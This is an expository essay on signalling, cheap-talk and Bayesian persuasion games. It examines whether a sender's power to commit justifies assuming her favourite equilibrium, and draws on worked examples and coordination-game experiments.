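# Choosing the sender's favourite equilibrium in signalling and persuasion games: does the power to commit include the power to select?

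## Senders, receivers and why their games have many equilibria

Sender–receiver games model how one person tries to influence another through information. The sender knows something the receiver does not, or controls what he will find out. The receiver hears from her and then takes an action that matters to both. Economists use these games to study job applicants and employers, advertisers and customers, and lobbyists and politicians. Many of the games have several equilibria, or self-sustaining patterns of sending and responding, and the sender may do much better under one than another. Economists usually assume that the players end up in the equilibrium she likes best.

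### The common form and three versions of it

Every version starts with a *state*, a fact about the world that affects what the receiver should do. Both players share a *prior*, the probabilities they assign to the possible states before any communication. The sender sends a *message*, and the receiver sees it, revises his beliefs and chooses an *action*. Payoffs depend on the action, the state and, in some versions, the message. If the sender knows the state from the outset, game theorists call it her *type*.

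In *costly signalling* the sender has to give something up to send her message. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) uses Michael Spence's standard example. A worker knows her ability but an employer does not, and she chooses how much schooling to get before he sets her wage. Even if schooling doesn't make her more productive, he can still learn about her ability from it, because able workers find schooling easier and so a given amount may be worthwhile only for them.

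*Cheap talk* is a message that nobody can check and that doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. The sender observes a number, say between 0 and 1. The receiver wants his action to match that number, but the sender wants the action to be somewhat higher. If he believed exact reports, she would inflate them, so she cannot report the exact number in equilibrium. She can still tell him which of a few intervals the number lies in.

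In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender chooses an *experiment* before the state is known. An experiment is a rule, announced in advance, that gives the probability of each message in each state. The receiver sees both the experiment and its result, and the sender can neither alter nor hide that result. This is what *commitment* means in the model. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), who made the approach popular in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the examples of drug companies that must register the design of a trial before it starts and schools that fix a coarse grading policy. The model can apply even if the sender knows the facts, provided that she is bound by the rule. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, distinguish persuasion from signalling and cheap talk by timing. Under persuasion the sender commits before the state is realised, whereas in the other two she picks her message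 after learning it.

### Equilibrium and beliefs

The usual solution concept is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. For signalling games, Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, of a graduate course at MIT, gives a definition with three requirements:

- Each type of sender sends a message that is best for her, given how the receiver would respond to every message open to her.
- After any message that some type does send, the receiver works out his *posterior belief*, his revised probabilities for the states, by Bayes' rule, and takes an action that is best for him at that belief.
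- After a message that no type was supposed to send, Bayes' rule gives no answer (it would mean dividing by zero). His action must then be best for him under some belief, but almost any belief will do.

Write μ₀(ω) for the prior probability of state ω and π(m | ω) for the probability of message m in that state. The posterior is then

μ(ω | m) = π(m | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(m | ω′) μ₀(ω′),

where the sum runs over all the states ω′.

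*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) gives the matching definition for persuasion. The sender's experiment must be best for her given how the receiver would respond to each experiment she could have chosen, and he must apply Bayes' rule after every experiment, including those he did not expect. Since she chooses without private knowledge of the state, a surprising choice of experiment does not by itself change his beliefs about the state. The definition therefore removes the free choice of beliefs in the third requirement above, but it does not specify what the receiver does when two actions are equally good for him.

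Bayes' rule also limits how the sender can change the receiver's beliefs. The posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior, so she can make him more confident of something in some cases only by making him less confident of it in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors that meets this condition *Bayes plausible*. They prove that rationality imposes no other limit, because for any Bayes-plausible distribution there is an experiment that produces it. An analyst can therefore first ask how the sender would like to split the prior into posteriors, and find the experiment afterwards.

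### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce the model with a prosecutor (the sender) and a judge (the receiver). A defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and both players know it. The judge gets 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise, so he is willing to convict when his belief in guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. She chooses an investigation, meaning which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the outcome in full.

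The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, since 0.3 is below 0.5. If an investigation reveals the whole truth, he convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation raises this to 60 per cent. It always reports "guilty" when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, it reports "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" otherwise.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The report reads "guilty" for all 30 of the guilty and for 30 of the innocent. The judge knows that half of these 60 defendants are guilty, so his posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5 and he convicts. The report reads "innocent" for the other 40, and his posterior for them is 0. The posteriors average to the prior, as they must: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Without being deceived, the judge convicts 60 per cent of all defendants although he knows that 70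 per cent of all defendants are innocent.

We can find this answer from a graph. Let v(μ) be the prosecutor's expected payoff when the judge believes in guilt with probability μ and acts on that belief. It is 0 for μ below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. If an experiment leads to two posteriors, a straight line can be drawn between the corresponding points on the graph. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica 2019) explains that the sender's average payoff is the height of that line at the prior. The best she can do, called the *commitment payoff*, is the height at the prior of the *concavification* of v, the lowest concave function lying on or above v. For the prosecutor, the concavification is 2μ up to μ = 0.5 and 1 after that, so her commitment payoff at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. The same construction works for any prior and any payoff function, though it is hard to draw with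 more than two or three states.

The judge is exactly indifferent every time he convicts. If he strictly preferred to convict after a "guilty" report, the prosecutor could mix a few more innocent defendants into that group and he would still convict, so she keeps adding them until his belief in guilt falls to 0.5. At that belief, acquitting would serve him just as well, and if he acquitted, her best investigation would produce no convictions. In this example she can avoid that outcome at little loss by making the investigation slightly more accurate, which gives him a strict reason to convict, but not every example has such a remedy.

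Her payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0 if she could not commit and instead chose her message after privately learning the truth. She wants a conviction in either state, so she would always send whichever message was most likely to bring one, and every message she used would have to bring a conviction with the same probability. But the judge's posteriors average to 0.3, so at least one message must leave his belief in guilt at 0.3 or below, where he acquits. That probability is therefore zero, and he always acquits.

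### Where the extra equilibria come from

The prosecutor's game already contains one source of multiple equilibria, an *indifferent receiver*. Lipnowski and colleagues make the problem more serious by giving the judge two sentences to choose from. He thinks them equally just, but the prosecutor finds one so repugnant that she would prefer an acquittal. His own interests don't determine which sentence he imposes, yet her payoff depends on it. A *tie-breaking rule* is an assumption about what he does when he is indifferent.

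A second source is *freedom in what messages mean and in what the receiver believes after an unexpected move*. Under cheap talk the freedom is about meaning, because messages get their meaning only from how they are used in equilibrium. If the sender's messages are unrelated to the state, the receiver does best to ignore them, and since he ignores them, she has no reason to make them informative. This is a *babbling equilibrium*, and Sobel points out that every cheap-talk game with an equilibrium has one, even when the two players want exactly the same thing.

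How much the sender can lose this way is easy to calculate. Let the state be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, let the sender want an action 0.05 above the state, and let each player's loss be the squared distance between the action taken and the one he or she wanted. The method in Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of the same course, then yields three equilibrium outcomes:

| Intervals reported | Cut-offs between them | Receiver's actions | Sender's expected loss |
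|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.50 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.018 |

Both players prefer the last row, but every row is an equilibrium, and in the babbling row neither player can improve the outcome alone. A milder form of the problem arises even when the players agree that the sender should reveal everything. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) discusses an example, credited to Kreps, in which the players' interests coincide perfectly but the same message can still be interpreted in more than one way.

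When messages are costly, multiple equilibria arise from beliefs about moves that nobody makes. In Wolitzky's version of the schooling example, a worker of ability θ who gets schooling s and wage a has payoff a − s/θ, and the employer pays a wage equal to her expected ability. Suppose ability is equally likely to be 1 or 2. In one equilibrium, able workers get schooling of 1 and earn 2, while the others get none and earn 1. Schooling of 1 would raise a less able worker's wage by 1 but require effort worth 1 to her, so she gains nothing by getting it.

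There is also an equilibrium in which able workers get schooling of 1.8, because the employer assumes that anyone with less has low ability. No one applies with 1.5, so the employer never sees evidence against this belief. Similar beliefs can sustain any level from 1 to 2, and the able worker's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1 as the level rises. In other equilibria, both types get the same schooling, anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and both earn a wage of 1.5.

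Game theorists have tried to reduce the number of these equilibria with *refinements*, tests that discard the ones resting on implausible beliefs. The Intuitive Criterion of Cho and Kreps, for instance, bars the receiver from attributing an unexpected message to a type who could not gain by sending it. In the example with two abilities, it leaves only the equilibrium in which able workers get schooling of exactly 1. Averaged over the two types, the sender gets 1.25 there, but she would get 1.5 in the equilibrium where nobody goes to school and the employer pays everyone the average. Selecting equilibria by the plausibility of their beliefs can therefore rule out one that the sender prefers.

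Sobel explains why refinements of this kind don't rule out any equilibrium outcomes in cheap talk. If a message goes unused, the receiver can read it as a synonym of a message in use, and the sender can alternate between the two. The outcome is the same as before, and no unexpected messages remain for the refinement to apply to.

However, if the sender can commit to an experiment and faces a single receiver, babbling is no longer a separate equilibrium because, as Kamenica and Gentzkow observe, the announced experiment itself establishes what each message means. The sender can still choose an uninformative experiment, but the receiver cannot force that outcome by ignoring her messages.

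The remaining source of multiple equilibria is having several receivers whose best actions depend on one another. Suppose each of two investors gains 1 if both invest, loses 1 if he invests alone and gets 0 if he stays out. Even if the sender truthfully and publicly announces these payoffs, both investing is an equilibrium and so is both staying out. Neither investor is indifferent in either equilibrium, and neither has misunderstood the message, but the announcement alone doesn't assure either of them of what the other will do. In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva work out the best information to provide in an investment game, assuming that the receivers play the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. This assumption is called *adversarial selection*, and it is the opposite of the usual convention.

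### Who decides?

The usual convention is *sender-favourable selection*, which much of the literature builds into its definitions. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the word "equilibrium" to mean the sender's preferred one, partly to simplify the notation. Bergemann and Morris acknowledge that they are "implicitly assuming that the designer can pick which equilibrium is played", and add that this assumption is no longer harmless with many players. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) still breaks the receiver's ties in the sender's favour in its leading example. Lipnowski and colleagues note that, when the aim is to predict what will happen, such tie-breaking amounts to selecting the sender's favourite equilibrium.

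Perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not justify choosing the sender's favourite equilibrium. It identifies patterns of behaviour that no player wants to leave once everyone expects them, but it does not explain how everyone comes to expect one pattern rather than another. Commitment, as defined above, gives the sender control of the experiment, but not obviously control over an indifferent judge, or over two investors who each wait for the other. One defence of the convention is that a principal with enough power to bind herself should also have enough to steer the others to the equilibrium she wants. The question is whether the power to commit includes the power to decide which equilibrium is played.

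## The argument that a principal who can commit can also select

### The argument in use

Lipnowski and colleagues note that one can defend the usual convention by arguing that commitment brings the power to steer, but they add that this argument may look less compelling when the sender is weaker. They had used it themselves two years earlier in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), where they study a sender whose commitment sometimes fails and "view the sender as a principal capable of steering the receiver" towards the equilibria she likes best.

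Their opening example shows how much can depend on this. A head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible in an economy that is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can make a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none (0). It is willing to make the large one if it believes the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, and the small one if that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4. Without further information, it therefore invests 1. The head of state announces how the central bank will prepare a report. The bank follows the announcement with probability χ, its *credibility*, and otherwise publishes whatever she wants.

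When χ is 2/3, her best plan is a report that reveals the state of the economy. If she gets the chance to interfere, she always has the bank publish good news. Good news arrives with probability 2/3 and leaves the firm believing that the economy is good with probability exactly 3/4. The firm responds by making the large investment, so it invests 4/3 on average.

At that belief, however, the firm expects the same profit, 1/2, from the large investment and the small one. If it chose the small one, the same report would give the leader only 2/3 on average, which is less than she gets by telling the firm nothing. She can't break the tie by making the official report more accurate, since it already reveals everything. Her whole gain, from 1 to 4/3, depends on the firm choosing the large investment when it is indifferent.

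Spelled out, the argument that it will do so seems to need four steps:

1. The principal can bind herself publicly to a rule.
2. Someone who can do that has, or thereby acquires, the standing to set the terms of the interaction.
3. Once the rule is in place, several continuations are consistent with everyone's rationality.
4. The others will therefore follow the continuation that she names.

### Binding oneself and binding others

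The models assume that the principal can bind herself, and Kamenica and Gentzkow list real settings that come close. In many of these settings, though, someone else binds her. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Drug companies register their trials because regulators and medical journals insist on it. Such rules make the sender believable, but a stronger party imposed them on her, so they hardly show that she can dictate terms to a judge or a regulator. The inference from commitment to standing seems more plausible when the sender writes the rules herself, as a firm does when it specifies in a contract what information it will use in performance reviews. In that case her standing may well influence how others respond, but she had it before she made the commitment.

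The standard model also lets only one side commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe in a footnote that if both sides could commit, and one of the receiver's actions were worst for the sender, full disclosure would always be an equilibrium. The judge from the previous section could announce that he will acquit unless the evidence removes all doubt. The prosecutor's best investigation would then reveal the truth. Her conviction rate would fall from 60 to 30 per cent, while the judge would decide every case correctly instead of 70 per cent of them. A defender of the steering argument could reply that bargaining power in these models means being the only player able to commit. That may be so, but then bargaining power is an assumption of the model and cannot be evidence for the convention.

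Several continuations are often consistent with rationality, as the example of the two investors showed. The principal has something to select only when there is more than one, but then the other players' rationality cannot explain why they choose the one she prefers, so the "therefore" in the last step needs some other support.

Commitment does not give the sender the power to select an equilibrium. In a persuasion game she commits only to an experiment, and the receiver remains free to choose his own strategy, which assigns an action to every experiment and message. If a judge finds two sentences equally just, a prosecutor can tell him which one she expects him to impose, but he breaks no rule and loses nothing by imposing the other. With several receivers, the sender would also have to fix what each expects the others to do, and a promise about her own conduct does not do that.

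In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), a leader commits to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome, and the other players see both. The paper acknowledges that with more than one follower, "it's not clear what happens after the leader commits". It assumes that the followers play the equilibrium best for the leader, so that her payoff is well defined. It also considers a version in which the followers commit in turn, which reduces the problem step by step to two-player games.

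Research on contracts treats commitment and selection as separate powers. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examines what changes when a principal who contracts with many agents cannot coordinate them on her preferred equilibrium. Li (2025), in *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider*, compares the value of the two powers. In one of Li's applications, a regulator subsidises a domestic firm but has no contract with its foreign competitor. Given a modest subsidy, the domestic firm will expand if it expects the competitor to retreat. If it expects the competitor to hold its ground, it won't expand, which gives the competitor good reason to hold its ground.

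To describe what the regulator can achieve, Li imagines that she chooses the domestic firm's output herself and plays directly against the competitor. A *Nash outcome* of this imaginary game is one in which each side does its best given what the other does. A *Stackelberg outcome* is the one she would reach by moving first and letting the competitor adjust. In settings where the two firms' actions are consistently complements or consistently substitutes, the comparison runs as follows:

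| | She can select the equilibrium | She must allow for the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Public contract, which the competitor sees | Stackelberg outcome | Her favourite Nash outcome, less the extra payments needed to rule out other equilibria |
| Private contract | Her favourite Nash outcome | Her least favourite Nash outcome |

The private row applies when the regulator's own payoff depends only on what the domestic firm does. In the public row she has full commitment in both cells, but she does worse without the power to select. Li describes the two powers as substitutes, because a regulator who can commit publicly but cannot select chooses among the same Nash outcomes as one who can select but must contract in private. A model can show only that the powers are logically distinct, and they may still tend to go together in practice.

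### Partial and full implementation

The same distinction is long established in mechanism design, where a principal writes the rules of a game for others to play, including the messages they may send and the outcome of each combination of messages. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, give the standard definitions. *Partial implementation* requires that some equilibrium produce the desired outcome, and *full implementation* requires that every equilibrium produce it. They call partial implementation the classical assumption and say it assumes that the designer can also choose the equilibrium. For the two investors, announcing the payoffs implements joint investment partially but not fully.

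*Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) points out that full implementation protects the designer against adversarial selection. This protection usually lowers her payoff, and *Informational Puts* (2024) calls the difference between her payoffs under favourable and adversarial selection the "multiplicity gap".

The *revelation principle*, one of the field's main tools, depends on the optimistic assumption. It states that whatever game the principal might design, she can do equally well with a *direct mechanism*, which asks each agent to report his private information and makes honesty an equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves a converse. Suppose the principal values a mechanism by some continuous rule that assigns it a number between her worst and best equilibrium payoffs. The revelation principle then holds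 in every environment only if the rule always assigns the best payoff.

The simplest case in the proof has two agents, each of whom privately learns a type, 0 or 1, and reports 0 or 1. Each agent loses 1 if exactly one of them lies and loses nothing otherwise. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is both lying, but the principal gets more when both tell the truth. Now suppose each agent can also send a third message, C, with payoffs chosen so that C is better than lying whatever the other agent does, and honesty is better than C if nobody lies. Nobody sends C, but having it available makes honesty the only equilibrium. A direct mechanism can't do this, because it offers each agent only as many reports as he has types. The principal would want the extra message if she gave any weight to the bad equilibrium, but has no use for it if she is sure of getting her favourite.

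Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, reaches the same conclusion for a designer who provides information. When the players are uncertain about the state, she can always restrict herself to action recommendations only if she assumes that they will play her favourite equilibrium. When they already know all the payoffs, she can also do so if she assumes that they will play her worst equilibrium. This is because they can ignore her messages and play any equilibrium of the original game, so even an elaborate scheme cannot remove the worst one.

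Every principal in this literature commits fully to her mechanism. If commitment were enough to select the equilibrium, partial and full implementation would coincide and the message C would be pointless.

### What can be said for steering

A better defence starts from bargaining power. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. An offer of zero makes the responder indifferent, yet he accepts it in the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. If he refused zero, the proposer could always do better by halving any positive offer, so she would have no best offer. Lipnowski and colleagues use this game to explain why an indifferent receiver must often side with the sender in equilibrium. The sender could make him strictly willing by giving up almost nothing, so he cannot refuse in equilibrium, even if he doesn't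 care what she wants.

This defence works where a small concession would secure the principal's preferred outcome. It fails for the judge choosing between two equally just sentences, because no evidence about guilt will make him prefer one. It also fails for the leader whose central bank is credible only two-thirds of the time.

Payments can widen the range of cases in which a principal who can commit can also select. Whitmeyer shows that if the principal can use unrestricted payments, she can come arbitrarily close to any equilibrium payoff with a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest. The result assumes that agents' types are independent, that each agent cares only about his own type, and that money enters payoffs additively. The principal adds to each agent's payment an adjustment that averages zero as long as the others report honestly. When they don't, the adjustments give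 someone a reason to change his report, and large enough adjustments eliminate every dishonest equilibrium. The principal can therefore select, but she does so by committing to payments, which Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly bar the sender from making.

The other main defence is that the sender can draw attention to her favourite equilibrium. As Myerson summarises Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point in *Focal coordination and language in human evolution*, anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them to expect it, and so to play it. A sender who moves first, in public, and whose aims everyone knows is well placed to create a focal point. The others may not believe her announcement, however, and a leader may do better to act than to speak. In *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022), followers who see the leader invest become certain that the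 other followers will invest too, and this selects the efficient equilibrium.

The principal's favourite equilibrium can also be the natural choice because every player prefers it. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) includes a stage of cheap talk and assumes that the players use the equilibrium with the most messages. It justifies this assumption on the ground that all three players do best there. That is a good reason to select the equilibrium, but it has nothing to do with the power to commit, and it would not help a prosecutor whose judge is indifferent.

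A weaker version of the steering argument still holds. Commitment fixes whatever depends on the sender's own conduct, including what her messages mean, so it rules out equilibria such as babbling. When equilibria differ in how others respond, she can expect her favourite if she can make the response she wants strictly better for them while giving up little of her own payoff. Otherwise she needs some other influence over what they expect or how they break ties, and her ability to commit is at most indirect evidence that she has it.

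### Bounds, predictions and advice

Kamenica and Gentzkow justify favourable tie-breaking without relying on steering. They say it simplifies notation and provides a useful benchmark when there are several equilibria, and they later add that it guarantees that an optimal experiment exists.

The prosecutor's game has no optimal investigation if the judge acquits when indifferent. An investigation that brings his belief in guilt to 0.51 would then win convictions in 58.8 per cent of cases, and one that brings it to 0.501 would win them in 59.9 per cent. The prosecutor could get as close to 60 per cent as she liked without reaching it, so for every investigation there would be a better one. If the judge convicts when indifferent, her payoff function takes the higher of the two values at the point where it jumps. This makes the function *upper semicontinuous*, which ensures that it attains its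 maximum.

But the need to ensure that an equilibrium exists does not justify the convention in general. If the judge with two sentences always imposed the one the prosecutor hates, the prosecutor would still have a best choice, which is to give the judge no information. The game has an equilibrium in which the judge behaves this way, and the prosecutor does worse in it.

How much the convention needs defending depends on its use. Lipnowski and colleagues point out that assuming favourable ties is harmless when the aim is to find the highest payoff the sender could get under any experiment. The assumption becomes a real choice between equilibria only when the aim is prediction or design.

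The commitment payoff is an *upper bound* on what the sender can get, whichever equilibrium the players reach. In any equilibrium with a single receiver, the sender's payoff is an average of values on or below the graph of v, and no such average can exceed the concavification of v. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the bound also applies to senders with less commitment power, such as those who use cheap talk or whose payoff falls when they lie. Sometimes nobody is trying to reach the bound. Bergemann and Morris call it "metaphorical" information design when economists look for the information that would make an economy's total output vary the most, because no actual designer wants output to vary.

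The leader with the partly credible bank can get at most 4/3. But to predict that she will commission a fully revealing report, we must also predict that the firm will respond to good news with the large investment. If it won't, both the investment and her choice of report change.

The assumption matters more when giving advice, because the person who takes the advice bears the loss if the assumption is wrong. A leader who commissioned the revealing report and met an unhelpful firm would average 2/3, when she could have had 1 by staying silent. *Contracting for Coordination* reviews work on a more cautious principal, who maximises the payoff she can guarantee across all equilibria. This caution can lower her payoff if people would have coordinated well, so an adviser with good evidence that they will need not recommend it. But the evidence has to concern those people, and the principal's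 ability to keep her promises is little evidence of how they will behave.

### When commitment is in doubt

Lipnowski and colleagues argue that doubts about commitment make equilibrium selection more pressing, because they suggest that the sender may lack the bargaining power to dictate which equilibrium is played. This is reasonable if the abilities to commit and to select both come from bargaining power, since evidence that she cannot commit is then also evidence that she cannot select.

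Even if a sender who can commit can also select the equilibrium, it does not follow that a sender who cannot commit is unable to select. Commitment is one reason to expect selection, and there may be others. In cheap talk, for example, the sender has no commitment power, but the players may still settle on an equilibrium that suits them all. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a different game in which the sender also lacks commitment power. If the receiver has a suitable action with which to punish her, some equilibrium gives her the same payoff as she would get with commitment. Selecting that equilibrium would be very valuable to her, and her lack of commitment does not rule it out.

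Even in the central bank example, it is doubtful that the abilities to commit and to steer have a common source. The leader's announcements lack credibility because the bank is weak and she can pressure it. A head of state with that much influence at home might also have considerable influence over the firm. Her power would then undermine her commitment while helping her steer, so it would be wrong to infer weak steering from weak commitment.

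In this example, credibility does change how much she needs to steer the firm. With a fully credible bank, her best report leaves the firm's belief at 3/4 half the time and at 1/4 the other half, for an average investment of 1.5. The firm is indifferent at both beliefs, but she can guard against it choosing the smaller investment by aiming for 0.76 and 0.26, for an average of 1.48. When credibility is 2/3, no report can push the firm's belief above 3/4 and still draw the large investment, because she would send the same good news whenever she could interfere.

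## Does announcing an equilibrium lead others to play it?

A sender can try to steer others simply by telling them which equilibrium to play. Her announcement binds nobody, so it works only if the listeners have a reason to act on it. Most of the theory concerns a slightly different case, in which a player announces what she herself is about to do.

### When to believe an announced plan

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Rabin describe Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together but are about to drive off in separate cars. The town has three good restaurants and a poor one at the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the station, and at most 0 if they miss each other. Susan says she is going to the second restaurant. Roberto could ignore her, since babbling is also an equilibrium, but Farrell and Rabin remark that people who reason this way tend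 to end up dining alone.

Roberto understands her, so he only has to decide whether to believe her. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests:

- An announcement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once she thought the listener believed it.
- It is *self-signalling* if she wants him to believe it when it is true, and only then.

Susan's remark passes both tests. If she thinks Roberto will go to the second restaurant, she wants to go there too, and if she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to go there. If the local custom is to meet at the station, Susan and Roberto could find each other there without speaking, but they would get 1 each instead of 3.

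A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. The speaker does better by cheating even if the other player believes her, and she wants him to believe her whether or not she plans to cooperate.

A player who announces her part in an equilibrium always passes the self-committing test, because if the others believe her and respond with their parts, she does best by playing hers. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this is not enough. Farrell and Rabin present his example as a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose what to hunt. Her payoff comes first in each cell:

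| | He hunts stag | He hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| She hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| She hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In the stag hunt, there is one equilibrium in which both players hunt stag and another in which both hunt rabbits. Suppose one player tells the other that she will hunt stag. If he believes her, he will hunt stag too, and she will then get 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. The announcement is therefore self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because she would like him to hunt stag even if she plans to hunt rabbits. She would then have the rabbits to herself and get 8, instead of the 7 she gets when both hunt rabbits. Since she would say the same thing whatever she planned, Aumann concluded that her statement gives him no information about what she will do.

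The listener has good reason to be careful, because hunting stag is the better choice only if he thinks the probability that she will hunt stag is at least 7/8. If that probability is p, he expects 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting rabbits.

Farrell had replied to this argument in 1988 that it matters whether the speaker chooses her action before or after she speaks. He found Aumann's criticism compelling if she has already chosen rabbits when she decides what to say, but thought the matter unclear if she speaks first. A speaker who expects the listener to believe her gets more from hunting stag than from deceiving him, so she has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to get both hunters to choose stag. They point out that a firm proposing to a rival that both restrict output also wants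 the rival to agree whether or not it means to comply, and yet antitrust law discourages such conversations.

Logic alone cannot settle this disagreement. If listeners believe such announcements, speakers have reason to do what they announced, and if listeners ignore them, speakers have reason to play safe, so each pattern sustains itself. The players already had two equilibria to choose between in the stag hunt, and once they can talk, they must also settle whether to believe each other.

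### Messages between players in the laboratory

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested messages in a similar game. The safe action paid 800 whatever the other player did. The risky action paid 1,000 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports the results for the last 11 of the 22 rounds. No pairs reached the better equilibrium without messages, but 53 per cent did with a message from one player and 90 per cent did with messages from both. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) suggests that messages work here by reassuring players. Both want the same outcome, but each needs to hear that the other will take the risk.

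These payoffs do not test Aumann's argument, however, because a player who chooses the safe action gets 800 whatever the other player does, and so gains nothing by misleading him. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, ran the same game and a variant in which the safe action paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 otherwise. Their 160 subjects in Manchester played ten rounds, with a new opponent each time, and in half the sessions both players announced their intentions by computer before choosing.

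The change in payoffs hardly affected what people announced but greatly affected what they did. In the original game, pairs who had both announced the risky action played it 137 times out of 148. In the variant, such pairs played it only 32 times out of 130.

Charness obtained a very different result with 252 people in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked on a slip of paper which action she intended to play, and both players then chose. One version used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, and in the other two a player lost less by hunting stag alone. Across the three versions, speakers announced stag 95 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of all pairs hunted it together.

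| Experiment | Who sends messages | Would a player choosing the safe action want the other to take the risk? | Better equilibrium without messages | Better equilibrium with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
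| Charness | One player | Yes | 16% | 86% |

Honesty alone does not explain how the Barcelona players behaved. When Charness gave 18 people a prisoner's dilemma, speakers promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time but kept about one promise in ten, and their listeners seldom believed them.

The 7/8 threshold, which is the same in Aumann's game and the Manchester variant, helps explain the two stag hunt results. In Manchester, after both players had announced the risky action, each took it only about half the time, so a listener who wanted to earn as much as possible was right to play safe. In the Barcelona sessions with Aumann's payoffs, speakers who had announced stag hunted it in 79 of 89 cases. That is 88.8 per cent, just above 7/8, so a listener could expect to earn slightly more by believing them.

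Charness also tested the Manchester payoffs with his own procedure, and 84 per cent of pairs reached the better equilibrium. The payoffs therefore cannot explain the difference between the two cities. The difference may come from having one speaker instead of two, using paper instead of a computer, or what students in each place expected of one another, and Charness does not claim to know which.

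He also tested Farrell's point about timing by having 36 people play a version in which speakers recorded their action before writing the message. Both players hunted stag in only 38 per cent of cases, compared with 88 per cent when the message came first and 13 per cent when there were no messages. Results varied widely between the groups of six in which people played. After a stag announcement, members of one group hunted stag 3 times out of 46, while members of another did so all 60 times. One would expect such differences if belief and disbelief in the announcements are both self-sustaining.

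### When the speaker has already committed

Aumann's objection is that the speaker may not do as she says. If she could bind herself to hunt stag, the listener would get 9 from stag and 8 from rabbits, so he would hunt stag without having to trust her. Commitment selects the equilibrium in this case because it fixes her action, which determines his best response.

A fully committed sender in a persuasion game commits only to her experiment and has no later action to announce. When she tells two investors that both should invest, she is expressing a wish they already knew she had, not a plan she could carry out or lie about. Clark and colleagues speculate that this kind of message is weaker than a statement of intention. In their example, where Red was the risky action, "I want you to choose Red" would have less effect than "I intend to choose Red", because only a statement of intention can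 draw on people's respect for keeping one's word.

The sender has less influence here than a player who speaks and then acts. The clearest evidence comes from the *battle of the sexes*, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* that messages from one player worked best. According to Crawford's survey, pairs coordinated 41 per cent of the time without messages and 95 per cent of the time when one player could send a message, almost always on the speaker's favourite equilibrium.

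The listener follows the speaker, even though he would prefer the other equilibrium, because he expects her to be at the opera and he would be alone at the fight. If she were an outsider urging two other people to go to the opera, neither would have that reason, so her success here is weaker support for steering than it looks.

The sender's success also depends on the receiver staying silent. When both players sent messages, coordination fell to 55 per cent, and three rounds of messages raised it only to 63 per cent. Farrell and Rabin compare the problem to two people who keep stepping the same way on a pavement. They expect two-way talk to fail when the announcements conflict, unless both players already know "who's in charge". They also report Rabin's result that, with enough rounds of talk, each player in any plausible equilibrium expects at least what he would get in the other's favourite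 equilibrium. A receiver who can reply may therefore do better than that minimum, at the sender's expense, but most persuasion models don't let him speak.

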